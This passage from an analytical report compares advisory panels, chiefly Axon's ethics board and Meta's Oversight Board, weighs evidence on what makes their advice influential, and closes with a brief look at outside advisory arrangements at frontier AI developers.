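The resignations probably led Axon to pause the drone project after the board's vote and private pleading had failed. Friedman and colleagues write that Axon kept promoting the drones in the media after 2 June and showed no sign of reconsidering. The pause came within days of the announcement, as the members left. The resignations made a dispute inside an advisory board into national news, which must have been awkward for a company that sells to public bodies and had presented the board as evidence of its care.

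Pressure on Axon also came from outside the board. The digital rights group EFF (2022) also thanked people who had protested on social media. It had no obvious reason to play down the members' part, since one of its own lawyers had just resigned from the board. Without the resignations, the backlash might still have led to a pause, but perhaps not so quickly.

The pause did not end the project. By January 2023 Smith was talking to teachers and policymakers to build support for armed drones. In July Axon bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian maker of drones and ground robots. That September it told The Markup that it had no Taser drone for sale but was still exploring the concept. A foundation that held Axon shares had also proposed ending the work, and Axon opposed the proposal.

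The members also lost their early view of Axon's plans when they resigned, and a panel can carry out a threat to resign only once. In return, they could criticise the project freely and publish the report on their year of deliberations, although their non-disclosure agreements still covered anything Axon had not made public. They could explain their resignations because Smith had announced the drones. If he had developed the product quietly, they might have had to leave without saying why.

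### The council that replaced the board

On 1 September 2022, Axon announced an Ethics and Equity Advisory Council, which merged the ethics board with a separate panel of community leaders (Axon, 2022). Axon calls the council independent, but its own vice-president for community impact was to lead it. Axon also named its chief product officer as the council's "Ethics and Equity Champion", to apply the council's principles in product development.

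The council has some advantages over the old board. Its members include community leaders, as the 2018 coalition had wanted, and it can communicate directly with the people who design the products. But outsiders can see much less of its work. In 2023 The Markup found no public reports or operating principles from the council, and Axon would not make its members available for interview. The old board's reports were also gone from Axon's website. Axon did not directly answer when asked whether the council was advising it on the drones.

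### The return of face recognition

On 2 December 2025, Axon and the police in Edmonton, Canada, announced a trial of face recognition on body cameras. Of the roughly 7,000 people on the watch list, 6,341 had police warnings such as "violent" or "armed and dangerous", and 724 were wanted on serious criminal warrants. About 50 officers wore the cameras but did not learn of any matches, which trained staff reviewed later, according to the Daily Herald's *AI-powered police body cameras, once taboo, get tested*, an Associated Press story.

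In *Exploring the future of responsible facial recognition on body-worn cameras*, Smith (2025) called the trial early field research rather than a product launch. He argued that the technology had become much more accurate and that oversight rules were clearer. He also disclosed that Axon had continued laboratory research throughout the pause. This is compatible with his 2019 promise, and the board itself had asked for work on reducing bias, though it wanted that work done openly and with independent researchers.

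The board's 2019 advice was conditional, so a trial six years later would be consistent with it if Axon had met the conditions. The evidence that it had is weak. Smith's post includes no error rates. Axon admitted to the Associated Press that distance, lighting and camera angle can affect accuracy more for people with darker skin, which suggests that it had not achieved the equal performance the board required. The watch list was also far longer than the small "most wanted" list the board had discussed.

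Democratic oversight was also limited. Edmonton's police commission reviewed the project in September 2025 and did not object. But Alberta's privacy commissioner received the police's privacy assessment only on the day of the announcement, and her office warned that it had not approved the trial. The police replied that they had to submit an assessment but did not need permission.

Friedman told the Associated Press that Axon should publish its evaluations and show how much the technology had improved since his board's report. He supported the idea of a pilot but said this one lacked transparency and accountability. "They found an agency willing to go ahead," he said. Smith wrote that the company was drawing on insights from its new council, but he did not publish the council's advice.

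A technical fault also stopped the trial's matching for a week, and the police asked for three more weeks in January, according to Biometric Update's *Corsight revealed as facial recognition supplier for Canadian police bodycam trial*. In the spring of 2026 the police still had to report on the results before taking any further step.

The 2019 advice helped keep face recognition off Axon's cameras in the field for almost six and a half years. Large technology companies also stopped selling face recognition to police, and Axon's rival Motorola Solutions chose not to use it on body cameras to identify passers-by, so the board does not deserve all the credit. In 2019 the members had said they would reconsider the question once the technology met their conditions. By December 2025 the board no longer existed, and Axon decided for itself that it was time to reconsider.

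## Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board, an outside panel, rules on whether particular posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads should stay up, and Meta has promised to obey. The board also recommends changes to Meta's rules and systems, which Meta is free to refuse. The same people issue both, often in one document, so Meta's responses can be used to compare how a company treats rulings and suggestions. That comparison isn't possible with Axon's ethics board, which could only advise.

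Meta's Oversight Board judges the company's decisions against Meta's own rules and human rights standards. It is not a scientific panel; the newspaper Dawn described its members in December 2025 as prominent figures from universities, the media and civil society. The board also serves one company rather than a consortium, although Meta has a seat on the counter-terrorism forum's board. Comparing the Oversight Board's rulings with its advice is still useful, because the two differ in what Meta agreed to accept.

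### How the board works

Meta, then called Facebook, announced the board in 2018 after years of criticism over privacy, hate speech and unexplained removals. The board selected its first cases in October 2020. Users can appeal Meta's decisions about posts to the board, and Meta can refer cases itself or ask for a "policy advisory opinion" on a wider question. By December 2023 the board had decided 74 cases and issued three such opinions, according to *Burden of Proof* (Shiffman, Miller and colleagues, 2024), which describes how the board checks what Meta does with its advice.

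Meta pays for the board through an irrevocable trust. *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, the Oversight Board's review of its first five years, explains that Meta can't take back money it has already committed and that members serve fixed terms under their own leadership. MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028* reports that Meta committed $130 million at the launch and $150 million in 2022. In 2024 Meta promised at least $30 million a year for three years. In May 2026 it added $13 million to keep the board running through 2028, Reuters reported. That is less than half of one year's funding at the 2024 rate, though the trust may have savings. The trust protects the board from punishment for a ruling Meta dislikes, but Meta will decide whether the board continues after 2028.

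When the board rules on a post, Meta must also act on "identical content with parallel context" if it has the technical and operational capacity. Meta decides what counts as identical and whether it has the capacity to act.

Sources disagree about how binding the board's rulings are. Geo News' *Facebook's 'supreme court' reflects on five years of mixed results* describes Meta's promise to carry them out as a legal commitment, while a law review article, *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy*, argues that they "technically bind no one". Either way, Meta imposed the obligation on itself, and no regulator backs the board as the FDA backs a trial's monitoring committee. The board says Meta has nonetheless kept its promise.

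Meta must respond publicly to each of the Oversight Board's recommendations within 60 days. The Oversight Board publishes its rulings, its recommendations and its own assessment of Meta's progress, and it publicly criticises the company when it chooses to. GIFCT's board also had to respond to its advisers, but those advisers had no right to publish.

### What a binding ruling changes

In September 2026 the board ordered Facebook to take down deepfakes of a Scottish councillor and a Muslim campaigner, Constantin (2026) reported in *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate*. Meta had decided to leave the councillor's video up. The board overturned that decision because the video contained hate speech against refugees, according to the board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views*.

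Cases like this are about the clearest evidence of influence in the eight studies, because Meta had already made its decision when the board reversed it. The FDA's intentions before a committee vote, by contrast, are usually unknown.

Each ruling covers only a small part of Meta's moderation. Douek (2021), in *The Oversight Board Moment You Should've Been Waiting For*, compared a ruling to a single water molecule in an ocean of moderation decisions. A former member of Meta's content policy team studied more than 100 of the board's cases in a working paper summarised by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. The board had corrected errors in dozens of them, a tiny fraction of the errors users referred to it and a still smaller fraction of all Meta's errors.

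In Platformer's *Where Meta's biggest experiment in governance went wrong*, Paolo Carozza, the board's co-chair, called it "a little bit of a fiction" that rulings on single posts are very meaningful in themselves. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, originally imagined a supreme court whose rulings would set binding precedents, but Meta kept the right to rewrite its policies whatever the board had ruled.

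So the board's effect on most users depends on its advice. In the deepfake rulings, the board could have the two videos removed, but its nine recommendations were not binding. Four months earlier, Meta had refused the board's request for a separate set of rules on AI-generated content.

### One record, several success rates

According to the board's five-year review, Meta has implemented 75% of the board's more than 300 recommendations. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing what counts as implemented.

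Meta's *Oversight Board recommendations*, a public table updated on 7 August 2026, makes it possible to look underneath. Meta sorts its answers into five categories and marks separately whether it has finished the work. In the year up to that update it answered 37 recommendations:

| Meta's category | Recommendations | Marked complete |
|---|---|---|
| Implementing fully | 6 | 2 |
| Implementing in part | 15 | 5 |
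| Assessing feasibility | 9 | 0 |
| Work Meta already does | 5 | – |
| No further action | 2 | – |

The success rate for this group is 30 out of 37, or 81%, if advice that Meta is still assessing counts as a success. Meta had completed seven, or 19%, and had accepted only two of those in full. Many of the rest are recent and may yet be completed. But three requests about banned symbols, which Meta answered in August 2025, were still under assessment a year later. A January request that reviewers not hear appeals against their own decisions was also still under assessment, though it doesn't seem hard to assess.

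Recommendations in the "work Meta already does" category are not evidence that the Board influenced Meta. Either Meta was already doing what the Board advised, or its description is wrong and it has refused the advice without having to say so.

Facebook's first replies, in February 2021, had the same problems. The company reported commitments on 11 of 17 recommendations, promised to assess five and refused one. Douek, a legal scholar who follows content moderation, compared each reply with the request and judged at least three of the 11 commitments illusory. Excluding them would lower the commitment rate from 65% to at most 47%. Two of the doubtful commitments, a new transparency website and links to reliable vaccine information, would probably have happened without the board.

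The third was a request for a special report on how Facebook had enforced its rules during the pandemic, when it had to rely more on automated moderation. Facebook marked this "committed to action" and said it would keep sharing the same figures, which the board had found inadequate. Douek called that a rejection. Shiffman and colleagues describe it as a misunderstanding that Meta and the board later cleared up by talking.

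In its first year, the board recorded only whether Meta had agreed to each recommendation. In July 2021 it set up a committee to follow implementation, then hired staff who now ask for published changes, internal documents or data before counting a recommendation as done. The board also states in each recommendation how success will be measured, and tries to make only one request in each.

Using this method, Shiffman and colleagues classified the 242 recommendations the board had issued by 11 December 2023. The rate depends on where one stops counting:

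| What counts as success | Share of all recommendations |
|---|---|
| Done in full, with published evidence | 17% |
| Also done in part, with evidence | 27% |
| Also work Meta says it has done or already did, without evidence | 46% |
| Also work Meta has promised but not shown to be finished | 79% |

By Meta's account, it had acted on 79% of the board's recommendations, but there was proof for only 27%. Meta probably did some of the unproven work, since it often withheld data on privacy or security grounds and sometimes didn't collect the data the board wanted. Among recommendations on which Meta had stopped reporting, the board could verify full or partial implementation of 41%. For another 29% it had only Meta's word, and Meta had declined, ignored or reshaped the remaining 30%.

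This is the most careful count available, but it comes from the board, which has an interest in a good score. The board's later figure of 75% is hard to reconcile with this strict method. The board had verified about 65 recommendations by the end of 2023, and 75% of 300 would be 225. Meta's table doesn't suggest that the company completed another 160 in two years. The 75% figure most likely includes unfinished or unproven work.

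The verified changes also tend to be the easier ones. About half were edits to Meta's published rules, which anyone can check by reading them. Changes to how software and reviewers enforce those rules across billions of posts made up 29% of the verified changes and 47% of those in progress.

### Small changes that reached many people

Particular cases give better evidence of influence. During the 2022 protests in Iran, Meta was removing posts containing a slogan that literally means "death to Khamenei", the country's supreme leader. The board argued that protesters meant "down with Khamenei". Meta reversed itself, and posts containing the slogan rose by 29% on Instagram across the same set of pages, groups and accounts. Meta's position before the advice and its change afterwards are both on record with dates, which is not true for most panels.

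The Arabic word "shaheed", loosely "martyr", had led to more removals than any other single word, because Meta treated it as praise whenever it appeared near the name of a banned person or group. After Meta adopted most of the board's 2024 advice on this rule, the daily number of widely viewed posts containing the word rose by 19.5%. News events could also have contributed to the increase, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but a looser rule would be expected to raise the number.

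Other changes were procedural. People who appeal a removal can now explain what their post meant, and 80% of those who appealed under the hate-speech rules in February 2024 did so. First-time offenders can take a short lesson instead of a penalty, and nearly 3 million people started one in the three months from January 2025. According to Turner's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (2026), written for Meta, more users now learn when Meta has removed a post because a government reported it.

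Meta might have made some of these changes anyway, since by early 2025 Zuckerberg wanted fewer penalties for his own reasons. But Douek notes that researchers had been asking Facebook for some time to put its scattered rules on Covid misinformation in one place, and Facebook did so after the board asked. This is evidence against the idea that the board only recommends changes Meta already plans to make.

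People also disagree about whether the changes were good. The Cato study found that the board's rulings on broad policy expanded expression about 60% of the time and restricted it about 40% of the time, but that the restrictive rulings had broader effects. Posts the study coded as left-wing stayed up in 90% of cases, compared with 41% for posts it coded as right-wing. The gap could reflect bias among board members or a difference in the kinds of posts that reached them.

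### The January 2025 overhaul

On 7 January 2025 Meta rewrote its hate-speech rules, loosening limits on what people could say about subjects such as immigration and gender identity. Zuckerberg also announced that Meta would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and move to Community Notes, which lets users add context to misleading posts. Automated systems would stop searching for less severe violations and concentrate on serious ones such as terrorism, child sexual exploitation and fraud.

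Zuckerberg said past moderation had produced "too much censorship". *Meta commits extra funding to oversight board until 2028* (Rooprai, 2026) reports that many people saw the changes as an attempt to please conservatives and the incoming Trump administration.

Meta did not consult the board before making what was probably the biggest change to its content policy since the board began work. The change fell squarely within the board's subject area. Meta could have asked for a policy advisory opinion, but the board's terms did not require it to.

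Some critics called on the members to resign, but they stayed and kept issuing rulings. The resignations at Axon had worked within days, but they came during a public outcry, whereas Meta's changes were popular with the incoming government. A mass resignation would have embarrassed Meta but probably not reversed the changes, and members would have lost their power over individual posts.

The board formally responded in April 2025, criticising Meta for acting "hastily" and attaching 17 recommendations to a group of rulings. According to InnovationAus, the board asked Meta to check whether the changes could do uneven harm around the world, especially in countries in crisis, and to publish results on Community Notes every six months.

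Meta replied on 20 June 2025, within the deadline. In August 2026 it was still "assessing feasibility" for both examining the new rules' effects on LGBTQIA+ people and removing the word "transgenderism" from its hate-speech policy. The June 2026 version of Meta's *Oversight Board recommendations* gives the same status to a study of the effects on people in "global majority regions", broadly Africa, Asia and Latin America. Assessing whether to delete one word does not take 14 months, so Meta had in effect said no while its own table listed the question as open.

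### Community Notes goes abroad

Later in 2025, Meta asked the board which factors it should weigh when expanding Community Notes outside the United States. This request did not cover whether to end fact-checking, and the FDA's committees show how much depends on who writes the question.

The board's 2026 opinion listed conditions under which Community Notes could do real harm, including repressive governments, organised disinformation, risky elections and armed conflict. Meta said in June that it would implement part of the advice. By September it was preparing to test the notes in 16 Latin American countries. It wanted them to become its standard way of adding context to misleading posts and might drop professional fact-checking there, according to The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026).

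In a statement on 10 September, the Oversight Board (2026) credited Meta with testing before expanding. But it had not received the first report it had requested, on how Meta would judge the risks in each country. It also wanted Meta to publish the American results before any expansion, and pointed out that the notes often rely on the work of fact-checkers. Meta had told the board that the two programmes served different purposes.

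The board probably had some influence on this rollout, but it is hard to say how much, because a company introducing a new product in 16 countries would normally test it first anyway. Clearer evidence will come from whether Meta excludes any country for reasons the board gave, and whether it keeps fact-checking in countries where the notes succeed.

### Which reading fits better

Good evidence supports the favourable reading. Meta changed rules and procedures that affect millions of people, and the record shows that it changed its mind in a few cases, such as the Iranian slogan. The board also forces Meta to respond in writing, which shows whether it has given reasons for its decisions. Without the 60-day rule and the public table, nobody outside Meta could see how long it had been "assessing" the advice on its hate-speech rules.

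Even so, the less favourable reading seems closer to the truth for high-stakes decisions. Meta delegated decisions on single posts, where losing does it almost no harm, and has accepted advice most readily when the change was narrow. It made the largest decision of the board's lifetime without giving the board a say, and the board has changed little about that decision since. The members acknowledged these limits in their five-year review, writing that the board "never gets as much access or influence as it would like".

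The board's advice on elections fits both readings. After Brazil's 2022 election, the board asked Meta for a measurable way to judge its election work, including published figures. The five-year review lists a framework for handling content during elections among the things Meta has implemented. But in October 2026, after Meta had wrongly removed the Instagram account of the "No Kings" protest movement before the US midterms and restricted advertising accounts belonging to Brazil's president, the Oversight Board (2026) complained that Meta still had no public measure of whether its enforcement worked.

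## What separates the panels that changed decisions from those that did not

Meta's Oversight Board can overrule the company on individual posts, but it had no say when Meta rewrote its hate-speech rules. Most of the other panels also had more influence over some decisions than others. The table compares all eight panels and gives the best-documented change, if any, that each brought about.

| Panel | Choice of members | Ties to the deciding body | Timing of advice | Advice or delegated decision | Duty to respond | Publication right | Best-documented change |
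|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA drug committees | By the FDA | FDA staff brief members and write the questions | Before approval | Advice | Must document its reasons | Members vote in public | Perhaps aducanumab's switch to accelerated approval |
| Trial monitoring committees | By the sponsor | Sponsor pays members | During the trial | Advice | Rare | No | Antibody arm ended at 314 patients, not about 1,000 |
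| IMI's Scientific Committee | From a shortlist | Two members had worked for a partner company | Often after companies had drafted the topics | Advice | None | Board could block publication | None |
| ICANN's security committee | By members, with board approval | Board's chair contributed to the dotless report | Sometimes early, sometimes after ICANN had set the rules | Advice | Public register tracks each item | Yes | Firm ban on dotless domains |
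| NIST's visitors | By NIST's standing committee | One came from a body linked to the faulty standard | After the failure | Advice | NIST replied on request | Standing committee published all seven reports | More specific rules for making standards |
| GIFCT's committee | By members, with board endorsement | GIFCT pays the chair and employs the secretariat | Often late or unrequested | Advice | Yes | No | Changes to working groups |
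| Axon's ethics board | By Axon, then on members' suggestions | Axon paid members | About a year before each decision | Advice | None, but Axon promised to consult | Yes, within confidentiality agreements | Withdrawal of a feature that collected web material |
| Meta's Oversight Board | Fixed terms, own leadership | Meta funds it through an irrevocable trust | After Meta's first decision | Both | Within 60 days | Yes | Reversal on an Iranian protest slogan |

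The evidence behind the last column varies in strength. The antibody trial's sponsor and Meta both recorded their plans before their panels disagreed, so the change is easy to see. NIST was already planning reforms when its visiting panel arrived, and doubts among the FDA's own staff may explain aducanumab's route to approval.

### Composition

Panels that choose their own members did not have consistently more influence, although they should be harder to control. The advisers to ICANN and GIFCT both pick new members subject to the board's agreement. ICANN's committee obtained a ban on dotless domains, while GIFCT's could not get a say in the choice of an executive director. Trial monitoring committees have some of the clearest influence, even though trial sponsors appoint and pay them.

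The more influential panels usually had knowledge that the deciding body lacked, as trial monitoring committees often do. By contrast, FDA advisory committees see the same trials as the agency, and IMI's committee advised drug companies about drug research.

The warning ICANN received about name collisions doesn't fit this explanation well, because ICANN accepted applications for .corp, .home and .mail despite it. A body that cannot check a panel's answer has to trust the panel or accept a risk it cannot measure, and accepting the risk is easier when someone else would suffer the harm. Name collisions would mostly have hurt other companies' private networks, whereas a sponsor that ignores its monitoring committee may harm its own patients and ruin its own trial.

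A panel's composition has a clearer effect on its advice. FDA committee members who advised a drug's maker and no other company were much more likely to vote for the drug. Kennedy's new vaccine committee opposed thimerosal, as he had for years, so he could accept its advice without changing his plans.

A panel can also be influential without being independent of the people it advises. *A Typology of Scientific Advisory Committees* gives the example of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Governments appoint its members and can change or remove parts of its report summaries, but many people credit it with building international agreement on climate science. Governments may find a summary harder to disown once they have approved its wording.

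### Mandate

Panels had the most effect when they answered a narrow question while the deciding body could still easily act on the answer. A monitoring committee advises whether one trial should continue, Meta's board rules on individual posts, and ICANN's committee wanted to forbid one technical practice. Advice on broad priorities had less effect, as IMI's committee found when it commented on research topics that companies had already begun to support.

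Axon's drone project is the awkward case, because the board gave advice on one specific proposal and Smith still announced a much larger plan.

How much a host must give up to follow its panel's advice probably explains both the pattern and the exception. Stopping one trial arm leaves the rest of a drug programme intact, and taking down one video has almost no effect on Meta. Smith had promoted the Taser drone since 2019, so accepting even a vote against a limited trial meant giving up a lot. Some panels with narrow mandates may therefore look influential because their hosts had little to lose.

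Panels that advise consortia have a further problem, because member companies can withhold money or cooperation that the board depends on. IMI's and GIFCT's committees both advised boards in this position, and they have the weakest records in the table.

Two other partnerships did act on outside advice. In the ACTIV programme, a government institute sponsored the antibody trial and could end the arm on its own. In the CA/Browser Forum, browser makers could make a certificate issuer's products unsellable. A consortium seems more likely to follow its advisers if one member can make the others comply, but four examples are weak evidence for a general rule.

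### Publication right

Publishing advice helped mainly by getting it to people the deciding body could not ignore. The FDA advisory committee's vote on aducanumab was already public when Medicare restricted coverage of the drug. Opponents of dotless domains could cite a published report. Axon paused its drone project after nine panel members resigned and publicly explained why.

Trial monitoring committees show that a panel can influence decisions without publicity. They work in private, and some charters forbid members from discussing their advice. But sponsors need information from them, and the FDA can ask for their records afterwards. A confidential panel with neither advantage depends much more on its host's goodwill.

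Publicity also needs a sympathetic audience, which Axon's departing members had and Meta's board lacked when it criticised the 2025 overhaul.

### Are a duty to respond and a right to publish enough?

GIFCT's committee is a test case for a panel that is owed a response but has no right to publish. The board met its obligation by answering the committee's 2023 report, but it did not address the complaint about the executive director or the request for itemised replies.

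By contrast, Axon's ethics board published its reports, but the company had no duty to answer them. In 2022 Axon announced its plan before the board had written up its objections. IHI's panel also publishes frank reports, but it is hard to tell what IHI's board does with them.

Meta's Oversight Board has both powers, and staff who check the company's claims. That combination produced a much better record than GIFCT's, including verified changes to rules that affect millions of people. But by the end of 2023 the board could verify that Meta had fully or partly carried out only about a quarter of its recommendations. Meta must respond within 60 days but has no deadline for deciding, so it can keep inconvenient recommendations under assessment indefinitely.

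Both powers also apply too late to affect some of the largest decisions. GIFCT chose its director, Axon announced armed drones for schools and Meta rewrote its speech rules without consulting their panels first. A duty to consult would address this if it were enforceable. Axon had promised to consult its board but broke the promise, and no outside body could enforce it.

Meta carries out the Oversight Board's rulings more reliably than its advice. Membership and publicity cannot explain the difference, because they are the same for both. The difference probably arises partly because Meta has promised to obey the rulings, and partly because losing a dispute over a single post does it little harm.

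### What studies of many committees add

Eight cases are too few to separate these factors. None of the larger studies measures influence directly, and the surveys mostly record what members believe.

The broadest survey, reported in *Politicians in white coats?* (2018), is favourable. In 2015, researchers contacted members of 46 British government scientific committees and received 338 usable replies, a 60% response rate. Of these respondents, 46% said the government followed their committee's advice always or nearly always, and another 39% said it did so more than half the time. Only 14% thought civil servants had a significant impact on the committee's decisions more than half the time. The paper concludes that these committees mostly supplied scientific advice and that officials rarely steered them towards a conclusion.

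The answers varied with the kind of work a committee did:

| Committee's situation, according to the member | Members who said the government always or nearly always followed its advice |
|---|---|
| Reaches consensus always or nearly always | 52% |
| Reaches consensus more than half the time | 26% |
| Science leaves little uncertainty | 59% |
| Science is less certain | 38% |
| Specific cases are a major part of the work | 56% |
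| Specific cases are a minor part | 40% |
| Does not handle specific cases | 33% |

These figures fit the FDA's tendency to overrule divided committees and the better record of panels asked narrow questions. As with the FDA, though, clear evidence could explain both why the panels agreed and why the government acted.

Rimkutė and Haverland (2015), in *How does the European Commission use scientific expertise?*, came closer to measuring influence by asking scientists who had served on the Commission's expert groups whether officials had already made up their minds. They wrote to 423 scientists, and 120 (28%) replied. Of those, between 82% and 97% agreed with each of four statements that the Commission had used their knowledge to understand problems or write legislation.

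But 70% also agreed that it had used science to justify choices it had already made. That figure may overstate the problem, because the statement was broadly worded and grouped with the statements about solving problems in the statistical analysis, and because fewer scientists agreed with more specific versions. For example, 44% had noticed a department looking for scientific arguments to support its own position.

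The most useful survey question was whether the Commission had a clear vision that the scientists' presence did not change. About 35% said yes and 54% said no. If most of the 54% were right, scientists often changed what officials planned. But the survey covered only the early drafting of laws, before national governments and the European Parliament started bargaining over them.

People who run committees also describe political uses for them. *Scientific Advisory Committees at the World Health Organization* (Gopinathan, Hoffman and Ottersen, 2018) draws on interviews with 35 senior staff, not committee members. Staff said that the organisation sets up committees partly for strategic reasons, including to build consensus behind high-level political messages. They also said that involving people with the power to act on advice makes action more likely but can compromise the scientific process,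 a trade-off that affects consortia too.

According to the study, the WHO also sometimes promotes advice from informal expert meetings as if it were official WHO advice, as it did with a 2016 report recommending a tax on sugary drinks. The study does not estimate how often any of this happens, but staff had no obvious reason to exaggerate the political uses of their own committees.

Research on committee design offers little insight into influence. Behdinan, Gunn and colleagues (2018), in *An Overview of Systematic Reviews to Inform the Institutional Design*, searched 1,895 records and found six usable reviews, three of low quality and three of moderate quality, covering 444 studies. They recommended committees of six to twelve members, with training and clear procedures. They could not make a firm recommendation on committee diversity, and they found little research on transparency.

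Only two of the six reviews discussed committees' effects on decision-makers. One, on involving consumers in healthcare decisions, covered six randomised trials, including one about patient leaflets. The recommended size may help a group reach a sound judgement, but it does not predict influence among the eight cases. IMI's committee had 11 members, the Axon board started with 11, ICANN's committee had 37, and trial monitoring committees typically have two to six.

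Members of US federal committees leaned left under Democratic presidents and right under Republican ones, according to Feinstein and Hemel (2020) in *Outside Advisers Inside Agencies*. They took a random sample of 2,500 people who served on the committees between 1997 and 2017, and estimated the politics of the 1,081 whose campaign donations they could trace. The expected difference between an appointee under Barack Obama and one under George W. Bush was almost as large as the gap between Susan Collins, a moderate Republican senator, and a former chair of the Democratic National Committee. The other 57% had no traceable donations and may have been less partisan.

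Feinstein and Hemel also found that agencies created and convened more policy committees when the president's politics differed from those of the agency's civil servants. They argue that agency heads use committees as a counterweight to their own staff. Under Bush, for instance, a committee on childhood lead poisoning helped political appointees prevail over career staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Under Obama, career staff blocked the reforms that a committee on family immigration detention wanted.

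Influence is harder to define when people inside a deciding body want different things. Suppose an agency's staff plan a strict rule, its head wants a lenient one, and a committee chosen by the head recommends leniency. The committee changed the decision if the staff would otherwise have won, but it only supplied a justification if the head would have overruled them anyway.

### Why members are more positive than evaluators

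In a British survey, 85% of members thought the government usually followed their advice, whereas IMI's evaluators found that its Scientific Committee had no significant influence. Some of that gap probably reflects a real difference in influence. The British survey covered a great deal of routine advice, such as on human reactions to veterinary medicines, while case studies concentrate on larger disputes, where politicians and companies have more at stake.

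Surveys also tend to miss committees that have closed and members who have left. The British researchers identified 83 committees but found membership details for only 46, and some listed committees had already closed or changed. Among members with more than five years' service, 71% said their contributions shaped discussions at least half the time, compared with 43% of those with less than a year. Experience may make members more effective, but those who feel useless may also leave early.

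Others stay on but stop contributing. In *The Scientific Advisory Board*, Beer, Hechler and colleagues studied the roughly 2,500 boards through which German scientists advise journals, research institutes and other scientific bodies. Members who felt they had no influence usually cut back their work or stopped, but hardly ever resigned. A survey could easily miss them. Many of GIFCT's civil society members lost interest in the same way, while Axon's mass resignation was unusual. The German researchers also warned that long service can make members less critical of the organisation they advise.

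Even a candid panel member usually sees only whether the policy matched the advice, not whether the advice influenced it. Two thirds of the British respondents spent at least a day a month on committee work, which gives them a reason to believe that it did.

Members may not notice procedural failures either. In a 1998 survey described in *Federal Advisory Committee Act*, a report by GAO, the US Congress's auditor, between 85% and 93% of US committee members, depending on the question, gave favourable answers about matters such as balance and access to information. GAO's *Federal Advisory Committees* (2020) examined 11 committees and found that several had not met transparency requirements, such as making key decisions in open meetings or posting documents online. These findings do not contradict each other, because the studies are 22 years apart and covered different questions, and members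 can sincerely regard a committee as balanced without knowing whether it posts its documents.

### Other explanations for influence

Deciding bodies may follow panels mostly when the advice is easy. The best evidence comes from the Government Office for Science's *A review of the Council for Science and Technology* (2021). The council advises the British prime minister by letter, and the review drew on 24 interviews about three letters sent between 2016 and 2018.

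Officials acted on every recommendation in the letter about regulating new technology and on three of four in the letter about care for older people. Results were mixed for the letter on entrepreneurship education. The successful recommendations tended to be specific, within the government's power and the responsibility of one team. The policy team had helped to write the three successful recommendations on care. One interviewee said that the most successful recommendations were "the things that are very easy for government to do". The review could not establish that the letters had caused the government's actions.

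Comparing panels by acceptance rate can be badly misleading if some give easier advice than others. Suppose a company accepts 90% of easy recommendations and 10% of hard ones. A panel that makes 80 easy recommendations and 20 hard ones will have 74% of them accepted. A panel with the reverse mix will have 26% accepted, even though the company treats both panels the same.

An organisation that wants advice may also design a better panel. *The Evolution of Scientific Advice in EU Institutions* (Allegra, 2026) describes how food scares in the 1990s, especially mad cow disease, damaged public trust. The European Union then separated scientific advice on food risks from policy decisions and created the European Food Safety Authority. The Authority's planners relied on leading academic scientists partly to win back public confidence. The scares would probably have made officials more careful even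 without a new advisory body, just as the Dual_EC_DRBG scandal made NIST want reform before its outside reviewers met.

Axon's board worked under much the same terms in 2019 and 2022 but got opposite results, so Smith's own views seem to have mattered more than the board's design. This is only a partial test, and Meta's case suggests that design also matters, because the company treats its board's rulings and recommendations differently. Even so, design seems to matter mostly within limits that the host chose.

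A host that welcomes advice may still listen to only some advisers. *The UK Government's COVID-19 Policy* found that government policy closely matched the advice of its main emergency science group, but that ministers ignored or excluded many other sources. The close match may reflect the group's influence, the ministers' choice of advisers, or both.

A panel may get credit for a change that was due to pressure from regulators, customers or the press. The FDA backs trial monitoring committees, and Microsoft and Mozilla opposed dotless domains alongside ICANN's advisers. Outsiders sometimes change decisions without sitting on a panel. Human rights groups refused to join GIFCT's committee and demanded an independent assessment, which GIFCT commissioned the following year.

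Sometimes, though, the panel adds to the outside pressure, as Axon's board members did by resigning.

### How strong the evidence is

No claimed predictor of influence has strong evidence, because no one has compared similar decisions under panels that differ in only one way. In the table below, "good" means a comparison rules out at least one serious alternative explanation, "moderate" means several cases or surveys point in the same direction, and "weak" means the evidence is thin or clear examples contradict the claim.

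| Claimed predictor | Grade | Main reason for the grade |
|---|---|---|
| A promise to obey the panel | Good, for small decisions | Meta carries out rulings more reliably than advice from the same board, but delegates only what costs it little |
| Advice that is easy to follow | Moderate | Several studies link it to agreement, but the deciding body may have planned the step anyway |
| Knowledge the deciding body lacks | Moderate | It fits monitoring committees well, but ICANN accepted applications for .corp despite its advisers' early warning |
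| Outsiders who can punish a refusal | Moderate | They appear in most of the clearest successes, but might have succeeded without the panel |
| Advice before the body commits itself | Moderate | Late advice did badly at IMI, but a year's notice did not help Axon's board in 2022 |
| A united panel | Moderate | The FDA and the British survey agree, but clear evidence could produce both unity and action |
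| Right to publish | Weak on its own | It helps when outsiders have leverage, but monitoring committees manage without it |
| Duty to respond | Weak on its own | GIFCT's board met the duty while leaving major complaints unanswered |
| Members chosen independently | Weak | Choice of members affects the advice more clearly than whether anyone follows it |
| Six to twelve members | Weak | The research mostly concerns the quality of group judgement, and several of the eight cases contradict it |

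Several of these advantages tend to occur together. A typical trial monitoring committee has results that the sponsor hasn't seen, a narrow question, rules agreed in advance and a regulator who can inspect its files. IMI's committee had none of these. The contrast suggests that the combination is powerful, but it doesn't show which of the four a panel could do without.

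## Advisory arrangements at frontier AI developers

Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, also take outside advice. OpenAI has an expert council on users' wellbeing, and Anthropic lets an outside evaluator publish reviews of its risk assessments. The industry's consortium promised an advisory board in 2023. The European Union has appointed a scientific panel that can send formal alerts to the regulator. None of these combines all the advantages of a typical trial monitoring committee.

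Unlike an advisory panel, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has formal power over the company. Fortune reported in October 2026, when Anthropic filed to go public, that the trust elects a majority of the board and that its trustees may not directly hold the company's stock. The trustees can therefore replace directors without management's agreement. Their power is limited because the founders control 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else and the trust's terms can change. Even so, the trustees would be a useful audience for an adviser whom management ignores.

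### OpenAI's wellbeing council

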